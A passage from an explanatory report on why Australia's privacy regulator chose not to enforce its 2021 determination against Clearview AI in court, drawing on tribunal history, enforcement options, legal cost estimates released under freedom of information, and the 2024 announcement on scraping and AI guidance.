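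The judge would consider the matter afresh, not just check whether Clearview had obeyed, according to the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia, one of the two courts that can hear such a case. Clearview could argue again that it had no Australian link, and neither Falk's view nor the Tribunal's would settle the question. The Commissioner would still have some advantages, because the court can use the evidence and reasons from the original investigation, and a certificate from the Commissioner counts as prima facie evidence of a breach. If the court finds an interference with privacy, it can grant an injunction without requiring the Commissioner to promise compensation if the injunction later proves unjustified.

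Under section 55A, the Commissioner must satisfy the court that the company "has engaged in conduct" that interfered with someone's privacy. Past scraping would seem to be enough, even if nobody could show that it was continuing. But the court "may" make orders and does not have to, so a judge would probably still ask what an order would achieve.

Section 13G separately allows the Commissioner to ask a court for a civil penalty. The penalty punishes a breach of the Act, whereas section 55A is used to make a company carry out a determination. When Falk published her findings, a penalty required a "serious or repeated" interference with privacy, and Sadler reported that the OAIC had not sought one. The agency was lobbying at the time for penalties for lesser breaches as well.

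The maximum penalty for a company was AU$1.8 million when the provision took effect in March 2014, according to Global Compliance News. It rose significantly in 2022, according to *A clear link extra territorial application of Australian Privacy Act explained* by Jacobson, Zhang and Liu. The scraping that Falk examined took place before the increase, so the lower maximum would presumably apply.

### How the whole determination survived the review

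Clearview applied to the Tribunal on 3 November 2021, the day the OAIC published the determination. The Tribunal gave its findings on 8 May 2023 but had not yet made a decision. Lander & Rogers explained at the time that the Tribunal still had to hold a separate hearing on whether to make its own declaration, and then formally rule on Falk's determination.

Clearview withdrew its application on 8 August 2023, before the Tribunal had decided on any orders. The Tribunal could otherwise have changed Falk's determination or replaced it with a narrower one. The determination therefore remains in force as she wrote it, including her findings on unfair means and notice, which O'Donovan did not share, and an order that protects individuals in Australia wherever their pictures are stored.

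Withdrawing left Clearview formally worse off, because the Tribunal's order would probably have covered only images from Australian servers. But it also meant Clearview avoided a fresh order based on up-to-date evidence. If the Commissioner went to court to enforce the old order, Clearview could use O'Donovan's findings to argue that its methods had not been unfair.

### What the OAIC considered in 2024

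In early 2024, some news outlets alleged that Clearview was still collecting images from individuals in Australia. The OAIC (2024) later said these reports contained no new information and relied on what Clearview had said during the Tribunal proceedings in 2023. When Falk saw a draft of that explanation, she noted that she had not checked it. She also recalled an article about the Australian Federal Police using Clearview through international contacts, and suggested a colleague who could help. The published version kept the explanation and did not mention the police.

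On 29 May 2024, Senator David Shoebridge asked at a parliamentary hearing whether Clearview had deleted the Australian images. Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind replied that the OAIC was looking into it. She said the question was hard to answer because Clearview was not present in Australia and compliance was a technical matter. She could not say whether the company claimed to have complied. In a written answer prepared for the Senate, the OAIC stated that Clearview had to confirm its compliance and that the Commissioner would consider next steps, but it did not say whether Clearview had sent any confirmation.

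Internal documents that the OAIC released under freedom of information law show what the agency was weighing up. On 3 April the commissioners had asked what a section 55A case would cost, what expert evidence it would need and how long it would take. The agency's lawyers answered in June:

| | If Clearview contested the case | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | AU$550,000 | AU$210,000 |
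| Time to judgment | At least one to two years | No estimate given |

The cost estimates covered the government's solicitors, barristers and most expert fees. The lawyers thought they could prepare a statement of claim within three weeks of instructions, and an application to serve it abroad two weeks later. But they warned that the argument over service in the case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, had taken about two months. The OAIC had already paid the security company CyberCX AU$20,000 for an expert report. Kind wrote that she was "a bit confused" to find that the legal team had obtained the report, along with further advice from counsel, when the commissioners had asked for estimates.

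Clearview's ability to pay was also in doubt. On 21 June, four days before the commissioners discussed the case, the company settled a group of US privacy lawsuits in Illinois. Because Clearview could not have paid a judgment, the plaintiffs received a share of its potential value. Their lawyers estimated that share at more than US$50 million. OAIC staff noted that a regulator could not make such a deal. Clearview's finances are a good reason to doubt that Australia would ever collect a large penalty under section 13G. They matter less to a case under section 55A, whose main purpose would be to have images deleted.

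The commissioners' meeting papers also included a recent Federal Court judgment about another American company, X Corp. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, had ordered X Corp to remove 65 posts containing a video of a bishop being stabbed in a New South Wales church. X Corp blocked the posts for users with Australian internet addresses, but the eSafety Commissioner wanted them hidden from everyone because people in Australia could get around the block. On 13 May 2024 Justice Kennett refused to extend a temporary injunction requiring X Corp to hide the posts worldwide. He thought a worldwide ban went further than the statute allowed. He also noted expert evidence that a US court would be highly unlikely to enforce it, and wrote that courts "rightly hesitate to make orders that cannot be enforced".

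The second point applies to Clearview, which also keeps its business and servers in the United States. The first is less of an obstacle, because Falk's order concerns individuals in Australia and would not affect the rest of the database. Justice Kennett was also ruling on a temporary order, whereas the OAIC would have been seeking final relief. He accepted that an order's educational or deterrent effect can sometimes matter when a court decides on final relief.

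By 1 July the OAIC had decided not to enforce the determination in court. Its officials then spent several weeks working out how to explain this. In August, one of them referred to the legal team's views on the "lack of practical benefit" in further action. He suggested publishing the agency's reasons, along with a warning to Australian organisations against using Clearview's services. The lawyers left the warning out of their own draft because it could imply that Clearview was still breaking the law and that the OAIC was doing nothing about it.

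### The decision to take no further action

On 21 August 2024, Kind announced that she was not satisfied that further action was warranted "at this time". She questioned whether the OAIC should "invest further resources" in scrutinising a company it had already investigated, and which had faced regulators in at least three jurisdictions and a class action in the United States. The OAIC stressed that the determination still stood and that Clearview was still required to stop collecting images and delete the old ones.

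Earlier drafts were more specific about those factors. In one, Kind was to say that she had no evidence of Clearview breaching the determination, and that the limits of current technology made it hard to find out whether the company was still operating in Australia. Another mentioned the difficulty of using her powers across borders and the courts' reluctance to grant injunctions they could not enforce abroad. It also acknowledged that the community expected clear action against illegitimate scraping, and suggested that Australia might need new laws.

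None of this was in the published statement, so none of it can be treated as the OAIC's official position. There are at least two possible reasons for the cuts. Falk had advised keeping the statement simple, and the lawyers had worried in a draft email that explaining what the agency had learned would "only highlight our limitations in preventing scraping".

The drafts nevertheless give a better case for stopping than the statement does. Neither the investigations in other countries nor the American class action deletes Australians' pictures. A US judge approved the Illinois settlement in March 2025, although 23 attorneys general objected that it was inadequate without an injunction against Clearview. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition service web scraping preserved with court approval* reports that the judge recognised legitimate concerns about the company's opt-out program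 but declined to change it.

The cost and difficulty of enforcing an order in the United States are more persuasive reasons. Outsiders cannot see what Clearview's crawler copies or what its database contains, so the OAIC might have spent half a million dollars on an order whose effects it could not check. But a court case could have settled whether requests to Australian servers amount to carrying on business in Australia, which matters to other companies that scrape the web. The OAIC could also have pursued the written confirmation at little expense, since it would know whether it had received one.

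Kind instead discussed scraping in general. She called Clearview's practices at the time of the determination "troubling" and said they were becoming more common as companies developed generative AI, which produces text or images after training on large collections of data. In an internal note of 3 July about Meta's use of personal information to train its models, she had cited the Clearview determination as an example of the OAIC acting against web crawlers.

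Part of her answer was to put more responsibility on the websites that hold the pictures. In August 2023 the OAIC and 11 other privacy regulators had said in a joint statement that social media companies and other publicly accessible sites must take reasonable steps to protect personal information from scraping. Falk had asked in 2021 whether platforms were doing enough to prevent and detect it. According to the OAIC, she had also wanted the review of the Privacy Act to consider restricting or prohibiting scraping.

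Kind also announced two sets of guidance. One would explain to developers of generative AI how the APPs apply to collecting and using personal information to train models. The other would be for organisations that use commercially available AI products, such as chatbots. The lawyers' draft had warned that indiscriminate mass collection of Australians' personal information carried a high risk of breaching the Act and could lead to civil penalties. In the published statement, Kind said only that organisations covered by the Act must comply with it when they handle personal information in connection with AI.
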